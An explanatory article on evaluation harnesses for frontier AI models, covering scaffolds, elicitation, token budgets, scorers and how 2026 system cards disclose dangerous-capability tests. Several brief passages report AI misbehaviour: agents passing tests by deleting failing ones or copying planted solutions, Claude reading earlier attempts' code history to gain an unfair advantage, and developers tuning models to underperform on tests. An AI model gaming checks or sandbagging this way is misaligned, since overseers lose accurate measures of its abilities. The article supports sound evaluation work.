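# Custom evaluation harnesses for frontier AI models, and why they can reveal more than published scores

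## What an evaluation harness is and what a score measures

An evaluation harness is the software that runs tests on an AI model. It gives the model a task, tools and a budget, records each step, and scores the outcome. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers use harnesses to find out what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, and a low score may be due entirely to the harness.

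The word "harness" comes from software engineering, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recounts how the term then spread to machine learning, where it refers to programs that connect a model to a set of standard tasks and measure how well it does.

### Models, agents and tests

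A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After this first training (pre-training), developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and use tools (post-training). Even then, a model on its own produces only text. It can write a fix for a computer program, but it cannot open the program's files or check that the fix works.

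An agent is a model in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four early agents built to test skills that a system would need to acquire resources and copy itself to new machines. In all four, a controlling program sent the model a prompt containing the goal and the available actions. The model could reason in writing before it wrote its next action, such as a command to run. The program ran the command on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and added the command and its result to the prompt. The model then used the longer prompt to choose its next action, and the loop continued until the model submitted an answer or the run met a stopping condition.

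The scaffold is the controlling program, which includes the loop, the prompts, the tools and the rules for what stays in memory. The harness is everything around the model, including the scaffold, the budget, the scorer and the sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent can run code without affecting other systems. Usage varies. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the machinery that runs and grades the tests.

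A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, contains reported bugs in popular open-source programs, and its scorer runs each program's tests on the agent's fix. People use most benchmarks to compare models or track progress.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, used the term "dangerous-capability evaluations" for tests of whether a model has abilities that could do extreme harm, such as attacking computer systems or manipulating people. They distinguished these from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities that way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Ordinary skills can qualify,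 since an agent that can find faults in a program for its owner may also be able to find them for an intruder.

### How one repair can fail in many ways

Suppose a shop's invoicing program rounds discounts wrongly, and two of its forty automatic tests fail. The agent has to change the code so that those two pass and the other thirty-eight still do. Repairs in SWE-bench Verified are scored by the same rule. If the model is good enough for the job and the set-up is decent, the agent reads the error message, finds and corrects the faulty line, reruns the tests and submits.

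The scaffold can interfere with this before the agent takes its first step. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of agent code that accidentally cuts the task instructions short. If the missing lines named the two failing tests, the agent has to start by guessing which tests they are. If the scaffold has no command line, the model must correct the code without running it. If it displays only the first hundred lines of test output, the model may miss an error message at the bottom.

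Memory matters more as the job gets longer, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The simplest scaffold that Kinniment and colleagues built dropped the earliest actions once the text exceeded this window. An agent using it may search the same wrong file repeatedly because it has no record of its earlier searches.

The token budget limits how much text the agent may read and write in one attempt. If the agent finds the faulty line but runs out of budget before changing it, the scorer records the same zero as for an agent that got nowhere. If the sandbox lacks a library that the invoicing program needs, the tests crash whatever the agent does. The task itself can also be at fault. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, which showed that an agent could fail because the instructions asked for a script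 without specifying where to put it, while the tests checked only one location.

Scorers also reject correct work. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the grading penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Fixes to the grading and tasks, along with a less restrictive scaffold, raised the score from 42% to 95%. These two scores do not show how much each change contributed.

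The model itself can vary between evaluations even when its name is the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different hosting companies may run the same model with a shorter context window or at lower numerical precision. Chance also affects scores. METR (2024) reported that success can vary widely across repeated runs, even with identical agents and prompts.

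A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget, the tasks and the scorer. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes benchmark scores as outcomes of a "model-harness pairing". Published tables usually name only the model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), readers then use one number for incompatible purposes: to rank models, to judge the field's progress on a benchmark, and to decide whether a particular agent is fit for use.

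Academic papers often leave out even basic settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited research papers that evaluate language models. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed whether the mode was on. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim without its test conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

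### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If the invoicing agent corrects the code and all forty tests pass, the model can do that job in that set-up, even if it later fails elsewhere. If the agent fails, the result proves only that this set-up did not do the job. The cause could be the model, the truncated prompt or the missing library, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

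A little notation makes the point exact. Write s(m, h) for the share of attempts in which model m succeeds in set-up h, where a set-up is a harness plus any further training of the model. A tester concerned about danger wants to know the best rate that someone could plausibly reach:

c(m) = max s(m, h), taken over every set-up h in a set H of plausible ones.

Any set-up used in a real test is one member of H, so s(m, h) ≤ c(m). Leaving aside luck in a small number of attempts, the measured rate is a lower bound on the model's ability. A high rate is therefore informative, but a low rate is compatible with either low or high ability.

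The difference c(m) − s(m, h) is the elicitation gap. If the agent repairs 20% of programs in the tested set-up and would repair 60% in the best plausible one, the gap is 40 percentage points. Nobody can observe c(m) directly, but if a better harness raises the score to 45%, the tester learns that the original gap was at least 25 points.

Evaluators have recognised this limit for years. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their results measured the specific agents they had built and "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls the point "a commonplace of AI evaluation". The same caveat applies to large recent studies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a single ReAct-type scaffold, the simplest common design, in which one model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. Its results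 are therefore a conservative lower bound.

However, an agent can pass the tests without solving the task. It can delete the two tests out of forty that fail, or copy a solution that someone left in the sandbox. Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved code history of earlier attempts. The solution may also have been in the model's training data. Even if an agent genuinely repairs one invoicing program, that does not show that it would repair another, or the same one every time.

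How much a failure shows is more disputed. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do, so a failure to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. METR's more practical standard, set out in its example protocol, is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance" on the test tasks. Under that standard, a failure is stronger evidence the more effort the testers have put in.

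Much of the disagreement is about what belongs in H. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse by people, only the abilities that people can elicit matter. For a system that pursues its own aims, H would have to include methods that the system might find but its testers did not. METR's standard fits misuse by people much better than it fits a system with its own aims.

### Elicitation and its means

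Elicitation is work done after training to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. METR gives three reasons for doing it when assessing risk. First, someone may steal or modify the model and improve it. Second, once a model is widely available, its users will try many approaches that the testers did not. Third, a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the tests while keeping most of its underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that ability harder to hide.

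How much effort to put into elicitation is unsettled. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties the effort to what a motivated bad actor would carry out, and acknowledges that further improvement will always be possible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that elicitation need not aim for maximum performance. For example, a shop owner who wants to know how the agent will cope on an ordinary day needs a measure of its typical performance.

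Here are the main methods, roughly in order of the effort they require. The cost figures come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed published results on the models of the time.

1. Prompts. The tester rewrites the instructions, adds solved examples or tells the model to work step by step. This needs no training, though the extra text made each run between about five and fifty times as expensive in the cases surveyed.
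2. Tools. The tester supplies a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. For the invoicing job, the decisive tool is the ability to run the tests.
3. More attempts. The model produces several repairs and some procedure picks one. In one surveyed method a second model rated 100 candidate answers, at about 200 times the running cost of a single answer.
4. Scaffolds. Someone designs and debugs a program that structures the work. In one of its 2024 scaffolds, METR (2024) had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose between them.
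5. Several cooperating agents. Copies of the model divide the job or criticise one another's work. Two of the scaffolds that Kinniment and colleagues used let an agent hand a subtask to a new copy with an empty context window.
6. Fine-tuning. The tester trains the model further on examples of the work. The computing cost was typically below 1% of the original training, but the tester needs suitable data, skilled staff and either the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or a training service from the developer.

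This order reflects the labour and access each method needs more than its computing cost. Extra attempts take almost no thought but can be very expensive to run, while fine-tuning can be cheap to run but impossible for an outsider. The methods can also be combined, as when a fine-tuned model works in a better scaffold with more attempts. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, although they had little confidence in any single estimate.

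Elicitation also includes getting a model to attempt the task. In the 2023 tests by Kinniment and colleagues, the models sometimes refused. The human overseers then replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to plan the task, and let the run continue. This was usually enough to prevent further refusals. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, and scoring refusals as failures would have measured how they had been trained to behave.

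### Where the idea came from

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for capability elicitation, along with a set of tasks, an example protocol and a first study of how much elicitation improves performance. The guidelines distinguish failures that are easy to fix from those that probably reflect a real limit of the model, and recommend treating the two differently. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Its resource page labelled the collection version 0.1 and warned that the method could underestimate a model's capabilities or overestimate them, for example if testers excused a failure that reflected a real limit.

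The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later turned its own practice into a checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which covers experimental design, shared records of what worked and what did not, and how to write prompts and scaffolds. It also links elicitation to particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. By July 2026, elicitation was also covered in the joint guidance of the International Network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The network warns that too little elicitation misses abilities the model has, and that elicitation fitted too closely to the test produces a score the model will not repeat elsewhere.

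## Deciding what the test must show

Comparing models requires a different harness from finding out how much harm a model could do. For a comparison, the harness should be simple and stay the same, so that a change in the score comes from the model. To find the most harm a model could do, a tester needs the best harness anyone can build for that model, even if no other model ever runs in it.

### Fixed harnesses and ceiling harnesses

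Write g(m, h) for the elicitation gap, c(m) − s(m, h). If an older model m₁ and a newer model m₂ run in the same harness h, then

s(m₂, h) − s(m₁, h) = [c(m₂) − c(m₁)] − [g(m₂, h) − g(m₁, h)].

A fixed harness measures the gap between two models accurately only if it lowers both models' scores by the same amount. Suppose an older model scores 20% but could reach 30% with a better harness, while a newer one scores 40% but could reach 70%. The fixed harness ranks them correctly but shows a gain of 20 points when the real gain is 40.

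The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes a similar complaint about METR's measurements. It argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR tested neither. METR now lists both among its options. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff try each new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set. The tasks and the procedure stay the same, but the scaffold can change from model to model. This comes closer to what users experience, but it means a jump in the trend may be partly due to a better scaffold.

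### AISI's capped series

AISI chose the stricter option for its series on computer attacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's time horizon on tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Every model gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

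On these terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

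AISI says plainly that the cap and the simple scaffold understate what models can do. It accepts this because results stay comparable over time, and because without the cap it could not calculate a horizon at all. The reason is in the arithmetic. METR, for example, fits a logistic curve to successes and failures, which can be written

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where t is the time a human expert needs, a sets the overall level of success and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives ln t = (a − ln 4) / b. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the data show no fall, b is close to zero, and the horizon could be almost any length beyond the longest task. A test needs failures to produce a horizon, and the cap supplies them.

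AISI's task suite no longer has enough tasks that are hard for frontier models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt despite the cap. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it always completed the sixth when AISI removed the cap.

AISI also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. This means g is larger for newer models, so the capped series probably understates the speed of progress as well as the level. A government can still use the series to see that ability is doubling within months, but 16 minutes is not an upper limit on what an attacker could get from Sonnet 4.5. For a fuller view, AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

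A ceiling test can run out of hard tasks too, and a better harness makes this happen sooner. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not set the bound. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgment partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

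### Setting the ceiling by the person feared

The "best harness that anyone can build" depends on who is building it. Because attackers differ in skill, knowledge and computing power, as the AI Security Institute recognises, each kind of attacker a has a separate set of plausible set-ups, Hₐ, and a separate ceiling:

cₐ(m) = max s(m, h), taken over every h in Hₐ.

A criminal can use any set-up that a novice can, and a state can use any that a criminal can, so the ceilings rise from novice to criminal to state.

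Developers already define some danger thresholds by whom the model could help. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, the High threshold for biology concerns meaningfully helping novices create known severe threats. The Critical threshold concerns helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 makes a similar division. Its CB-1 level covers helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and its CB-2 level covers functionally replacing the rare experts needed to make a new one. For computer attacks, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro measured help in money. Its staff worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several major attacks, and asked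 how far a model built into an AI system could reduce that cost.

The table turns three kinds of attacker into rough harness requirements. The sums and times are illustrative.

| | Novice | Skilled criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one | Knows the usual tools and can correct the model | Has specialists for every stage |
| Scaffold | A commercial product or free download, unchanged | A public agent, adapted over days or weeks | A purpose-built system, developed over months |
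| Money per attempt | Tens of dollars | Hundreds or thousands | Little practical limit |
| Model | As released | As released, with attempts to get round refusals | Possibly stolen and trained further |

The novice column changes fastest. Once someone publishes a good scaffold, novices who could never have written it can download it, so a novice test from a year ago may already be out of date. A novice test may also need human participants, because a novice can fail by trusting a wrong answer, and testing an agent alone cannot reveal that. Few testers can match a state's engineers, so they have to leave a safety margin or say that their result does not cover states.

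### From a criminal group to a specification

Take a ransom gang of three people who have broken into networks before but have never built an AI system. They have bought a stolen password for a small company. The tester wants to know whether a model could get them from that password to control of the company's file servers. A specification might look like this:

- **Task:** a simulated office network in which the agent starts with one employee's account. AISI's ranges are a reasonable pattern, since they also begin after the first break-in. They have no active defenders, so success there would not show that the attack works against a company with a security team.
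- **Scaffold:** a public coding agent, which one engineer has two weeks to adapt using practice networks that are not in the test.
- **Tools:** a command line, Python, public documentation and the intrusion software that such a gang would already own.
- **Budget:** $500 per attempt. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that buys 100 million tokens, forty times AISI's cap.
- **Human help:** up to five short hints from someone with the gang's level of experience, all recorded. A second set of runs has no hints.
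- **Model:** a version that does not refuse the task, since the gang may find a way round refusals.
- **Score:** control of the file servers, with a record of every intermediate step.
- **Decision rule, written in advance:** one genuine success in ten attempts counts as having the ability. If there is none, a second engineer gets a week to improve the scaffold before anyone draws a conclusion.

Most of these choices would be wrong for measuring a trend, because the hints vary between runs, the engineer's two weeks of work may help one model more than another, and next year's public agent will be different. A test without hints measures what the model can do alone, which suits a threshold about autonomous attacks but understates how much the model can help skilled criminals.

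The decision rule must be set before the test is run, because a number is easy to explain away afterwards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed Anthropic's latest biology results and agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have counted as reaching it.

### Who builds harnesses, and for whom

METR, a non-profit, concentrates on whether models could speed up or automate AI research. It had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's ordinary time-horizon measurements take at least one to two weeks, so ten business days leaves little time to build a custom scaffold. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic,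 including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and supplemented it with a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR signed off on them.

AISI tracks the growth of cyber ability so that governments can prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

Irregular is a security company that tests models for their developers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests run with OpenAI. In the hardest, FrontierCyber, the model has to attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular does not report the scaffold, the token budget or the number of attempts per challenge. The result is good evidence that Astra is the stronger attacker, but without these details a reader cannot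 judge how many more challenges it could solve with a different setup.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. Its staff can also test snapshots taken during training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Outsiders see these only if the company lets them.

### What the 2026 system cards disclose

OpenAI says in the Astra card that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that its results are a lower bound. It discloses more detail on some subjects than on others.

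It describes one ceiling test of computer attacks fairly well. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that share the work). Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, ran its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The browser build it had attacked lacked some security measures, so the experts asked it to attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also broke the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

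Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its tests had no public internet access and used different targets, so nobody can say how much of the difference in results is due to the harness. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it would have had a weaker case for concluding that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI does not report how many times it ran the expert-led test or how many tokens the runs used. It mentions a token cap for ExploitGym, a public benchmark of exploit writing, but does not give the number in the text.

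In biology, OpenAI gives more attention to refusals than to scaffolds. Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI calls the adjusted figure a conservative upper bound, but it accounts only for the effect of refusals. A wrong answer that a better prompt would have corrected still counts as wrong. For some tests of expert-level design, OpenAI also lists the tools, such as Python, web search and specialised biological models.

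OpenAI discloses least about its tests of AI research, where it concluded that Astra had not reached the High threshold. A negative conclusion depends most on elicitation, yet OpenAI describes the computing resources and time limits of these tests without describing the scaffold or any work to improve it. In one test, it cut the time limit from ten hours to five. In another, based on machine-learning competitions, it used a harness with extra computing power to produce strong reference solutions, then ranked them against solutions Astra had produced without that harness. The score therefore measures Astra's performance in the plainer set-up, although OpenAI had a stronger one available.

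Anthropic reports in its Mythos 5.1 card whether each test used the extra safeguards, and it uses the final snapshot unless it says otherwise. The biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card shows how a harness can affect a test with human participants. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, but the teams also reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model, so the same people and model might have produced better work with a smoother product.

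Even a disclosed setting can be misreported. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publishing it, changing "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who compared models using the first version would have mistaken an uncapped result for a capped one.

Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary, records that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyber ability, an early-warning level, but not the Critical Capability Level above it. Readers cannot tell from such a result whether the model would have reached the higher level with a better scaffold.

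## Building the agent loop

Most scaffolds, including those that system cards don't describe, are variations on one short program. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and finds a version of the ReAct loop in all of them. The versions differ in small design choices, many of which can turn a success into a failure.

### The loop and one run through it

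In pseudocode, with the scorer at the end, the loop looks like this:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + task
finished = false
while not finished:
    reply  = call_model(history)        # retry if the connection fails
    action = parse(reply)
    add reply to history
    if action is "submit":
        finished = true
    else if there is no action:
        add "continue, or submit" to history
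    else:
        output = run_in_sandbox(action, time_limit)
        add shorten(output) to history
    if the budget is used up:
        finished = true
score = run_scorer(sandbox, answer)
```

In the earlier invoicing example, two of the program's forty tests fail. Suppose the program rounds the discount on each item when it should round once, on the whole invoice. On three items at $1.25 with 15% off, it deducts 57 cents instead of 56. A successful run might go as follows.

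| Turn | The model's action | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run all the tests | 38 passed, 2 failed: expected 0.56, got 0.57 |
| 2 | Open the discount file | The file's 60 lines, numbered |
| 3 | Replace the line that rounds each discount | Error: this text occurs twice in the file |
| 4 | Replace it again, quoting the line above it too | File changed |
| 5 | Run all the tests | 40 passed |
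| 6 | Submit | Nothing; the loop ends |

The scorer then runs the forty tests itself and records a success.

By turn 6 the model has read the first test results five times, because the harness sends the whole history with every call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, acknowledges that the amount of text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of calls. If each turn adds k tokens, a run of n turns sends about

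k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1) / 2.

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the harness resends the full transcript every time, the fiftieth prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2.55 million in total. Providers make this cheaper by reusing their earlier computation on the unchanged part of the prompt. A token limit may or may not count the repeated tokens, so two harnesses with the same nominal budget can allow very different amounts of work.

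### From the prompt to the command

Bolin describes how Codex builds its first prompt. It starts with general instructions and tool definitions, then adds a description of the sandbox, any project instructions, the current folder and finally the user's request. The sandbox description includes an instruction on when the model should ask the user for permission to run a command. In an unattended test, nobody can answer, so the tester has to change that instruction or supply automatic answers.

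The prompt can also change without the tester noticing. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex now fetches its instructions for each model from OpenAI's servers, so the same version could run with different instructions a month later. A tester who wants to repeat a result therefore needs to save the full prompt as well as the version number.

Calls to the model sometimes fail because of a network fault or a provider's limit on traffic. Without retries, the harness would record these errors as failed repairs. When METR ran Codex and Claude Code on its own tasks, it had to add retries for requests that timed out. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, can exclude time spent waiting on retries from the agent's working time. It can also repeat a request that a content filter has blocked. Repeating blocked requests suits a test of ability, but it would hide how often ordinary users get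 a refusal.

Providers sometimes answer with a different model from the one requested, for instance after a refusal. *Setting Limits*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect documentation, mentions this because it affects the price of a run. It can also mislead testers, who may credit one model with another's work unless the harness logs which model replied.

Next, the harness has to turn the reply into an action. mini-SWE-agent, a research agent with a core of about 100 lines, accepts shell commands and stops after several malformed replies in a row. Larger agents define separate tools for reading, searching and editing, each with its own arguments. These definitions are easy to get wrong. Barbaste and colleagues print a 90-line example harness that gives the model each tool's name but not its arguments, so the model would have to guess them.

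File editing causes particular trouble. Some agents require the quoted text to match exactly one place in the file, as in turn 3 of the repair. Others accept a near match, which tolerates small errors but risks changing the wrong lines. OpenCode, an open-source agent, gives GPT models a patch format and most other models a search-and-replace tool. A harness that uses one format for every model may handicap those that work better with another.

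A reply can also hit its length limit halfway through a command. Pi, another open-source agent, does not run any action from a cut-off reply, because an incomplete command can still look valid. Without that check, an agent rewriting the discount file could replace it with only the first half of the new version.

Each command needs its own time limit, or one that hangs will use up the rest of the run. One example in Inspect's documentation allows three minutes per command and fifteen for the task. If the forty invoicing tests took four minutes, an agent under the three-minute limit would never see the full results. The choice of shell also matters. mini-SWE-agent starts a new shell for every command, so a model that changes folder in one command is back in the original folder for the next.

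### Output, budget and the decision to stop

Most harnesses shorten long output. The 90-line example keeps only the first 25,000 characters, although keeping the beginning and the end would be safer. The example handles errors well by sending the model the error message when a tool fails, so the model can try something else.

The history may eventually fill the context window. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, which documents Inspect's built-in agent, says the run then ends by default. A tester can instead have Inspect trim the conversation by roughly 30%, or turn on compaction.

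Inspect can limit time, messages, model calls, tokens and cost. It still scores a run that reaches a limit, though nearly always as incorrect. The invoicing repair could be an exception, because if the budget ran out after turn 4, the corrected file would already be in the sandbox and a scorer that runs the tests would pass it. On a task that needs a written answer, an agent that had worked out the solution but not submitted it would be marked incorrect.

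Testers also have to decide whether to tell the model how much budget remains. METR added messages giving the remaining token count to both Codex and Claude Code. A model given this information can stop exploring and submit its best answer in time, but it may also rush. METR checked its runs for a burst of late submissions, which would suggest that agents were rushing as their tokens ran out. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, gives the model one last call to summarise its work when the budget runs out.

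Harnesses also differ in what ends a run. In Codex, the model ends its turn by writing a message with no tool call. This works well when a person is at the keyboard, since the message may be a question. In METR's unattended runs, GPT-5 often finished with a report addressed to a user, though none was present, and in one case offered to commit its changes. A model can also write that it will run the tests but not call the tool, which ends the run with the repair unchecked. Inspect's ReAct agent avoids this by requiring the model to call a submit tool. If a reply contains no tool call, Inspect prompts the model to continue or submit.

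Some harnesses check the model's work before letting it stop. Aider, an early open-source agent, can send code and test errors back to the model up to three times. Hermes can block a final answer if the model has changed code without testing it afterwards. These checks help models that don't reliably test their own work, so the score partly reflects the harness's checking.

Inspect allows one attempt by default, but it can also score a submission and let the model try again if the answer is wrong. Retries are reasonable for the invoicing repair, because a programmer would see the test results anyway. They give the model an unrealistic advantage on tasks where a real user would get no such feedback.

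Several harnesses also stop agents that appear to be stuck. Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three, and rejects the request automatically if nobody is there. These rules save money but can also stop an agent that is sensibly checking on a slow job. Claude Code and Codex have no such automatic check.

Finally, the scorer may not suit the scaffold. In METR's runs with Codex and Claude Code, the scorer rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the problem by reading runs in which these agents did much worse than its usual scaffolds, and rescored them. Such comparisons can miss faults that affect both sets of scaffolds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports a broader review of 6,390 transcripts, which found problems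 including refusals and faulty tool use.

### Five designs

ReAct is the baseline. Each action takes one model call, and a tester can read the run as a single sequence of actions and results, but nothing checks an action before it runs.

METR originally developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Before every action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness runs only the action with the highest rating. In the invoicing repair, one actor might propose running a failing test, another opening the discount file, and a third searching for every use of rounding.

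This lets the model reject a bad idea before acting on it, which is most useful when an action is hard to undo. But it takes more calls. With one adviser, *a* actors and *r* raters, each action takes 1 + *a* + *r* calls. Three actors and two raters would need six calls where ReAct needs one, leaving fewer actions for the same token budget. The raters also have to judge each action without seeing its result.

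A planner-then-executor scaffold has the model write a plan before it changes anything. The ReAct loops in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe now include a planning mode in which the model can read the code but not edit it. In Gemini CLI, the user must approve the plan before work begins, so an unattended test has to approve it automatically or leave the mode off.

Planning helps keep a long task on track, but the model makes its plan when it has the least information about the problem. METR saw a related failure in Claude Code, whose instructions encourage to-do lists for long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

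Codex is similar to ReAct but has a more sophisticated editing tool, a tool for updating a plan and much longer instructions. OpenAI has optimised it for its own models, which should help them but makes Codex a less neutral harness for comparing them with others. Its effort setting can also change the design. Barbaste and colleagues report that "ultra", the setting OpenAI used for Astra's browser attack, combines maximum reasoning with automatic delegation to subagents.

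Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Each subagent keeps its own history and returns a report. This keeps the main history shorter, but the main agent may miss details that the report leaves out. Several agents also use more tokens than one. Anthropic found that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, although a single agent also uses more than a chat.

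Background subagents in Claude Code cannot ask the user for approval, so they cannot run any command that requires it. A tester who overlooks this may mistake a permission setting for a lack of ability. Barbaste and colleagues based their account of Claude Code on a copy of its source code that circulated in March 2026, and the product has changed since.

The choice also depends on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

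### What production agents have in common

All eleven agents use loops that their developers wrote themselves, without general-purpose agent frameworks such as LangChain. The agents find code using text search, file names and the structure of the code. None compares numerical representations of the code's meaning, a common method in other AI products. Seven automatically summarise their history when it reaches a set length. A tester who wants a realistic coding scaffold can therefore start with a shell, text search and a reliable way to edit files.

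The largest agents contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code or more, but much of it handles safety, user interfaces and add-ons. On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent's reported results are in the same range as those of far larger systems, which suggests that a small loop is enough for many short repairs. This comparison is weak evidence about harder tasks, and the scores come from different models and dates. Barbaste and colleagues did not run the agents themselves.

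Their study also shows why testers should read a harness's code as well as its prompts. OpenCode tells the model that an edit will fail unless it has read the file first, but the source code contains no such check. A tester who relied on the description would wrongly assume that the harness enforces this rule.

These products also change quickly. Between April and July 2026, the Codex source grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million. A report that a model ran "in Codex" is therefore hard to interpret without a version and a date.

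### Inspect and METR's move from Vivaria

Besides the loop, a tester needs sandboxes, connections to many model providers, limits, logs and a way to run hundreds of attempts at once. AISI released Inspect in May 2024 so that other organisations would not have to build these themselves. It now develops the framework with Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire.

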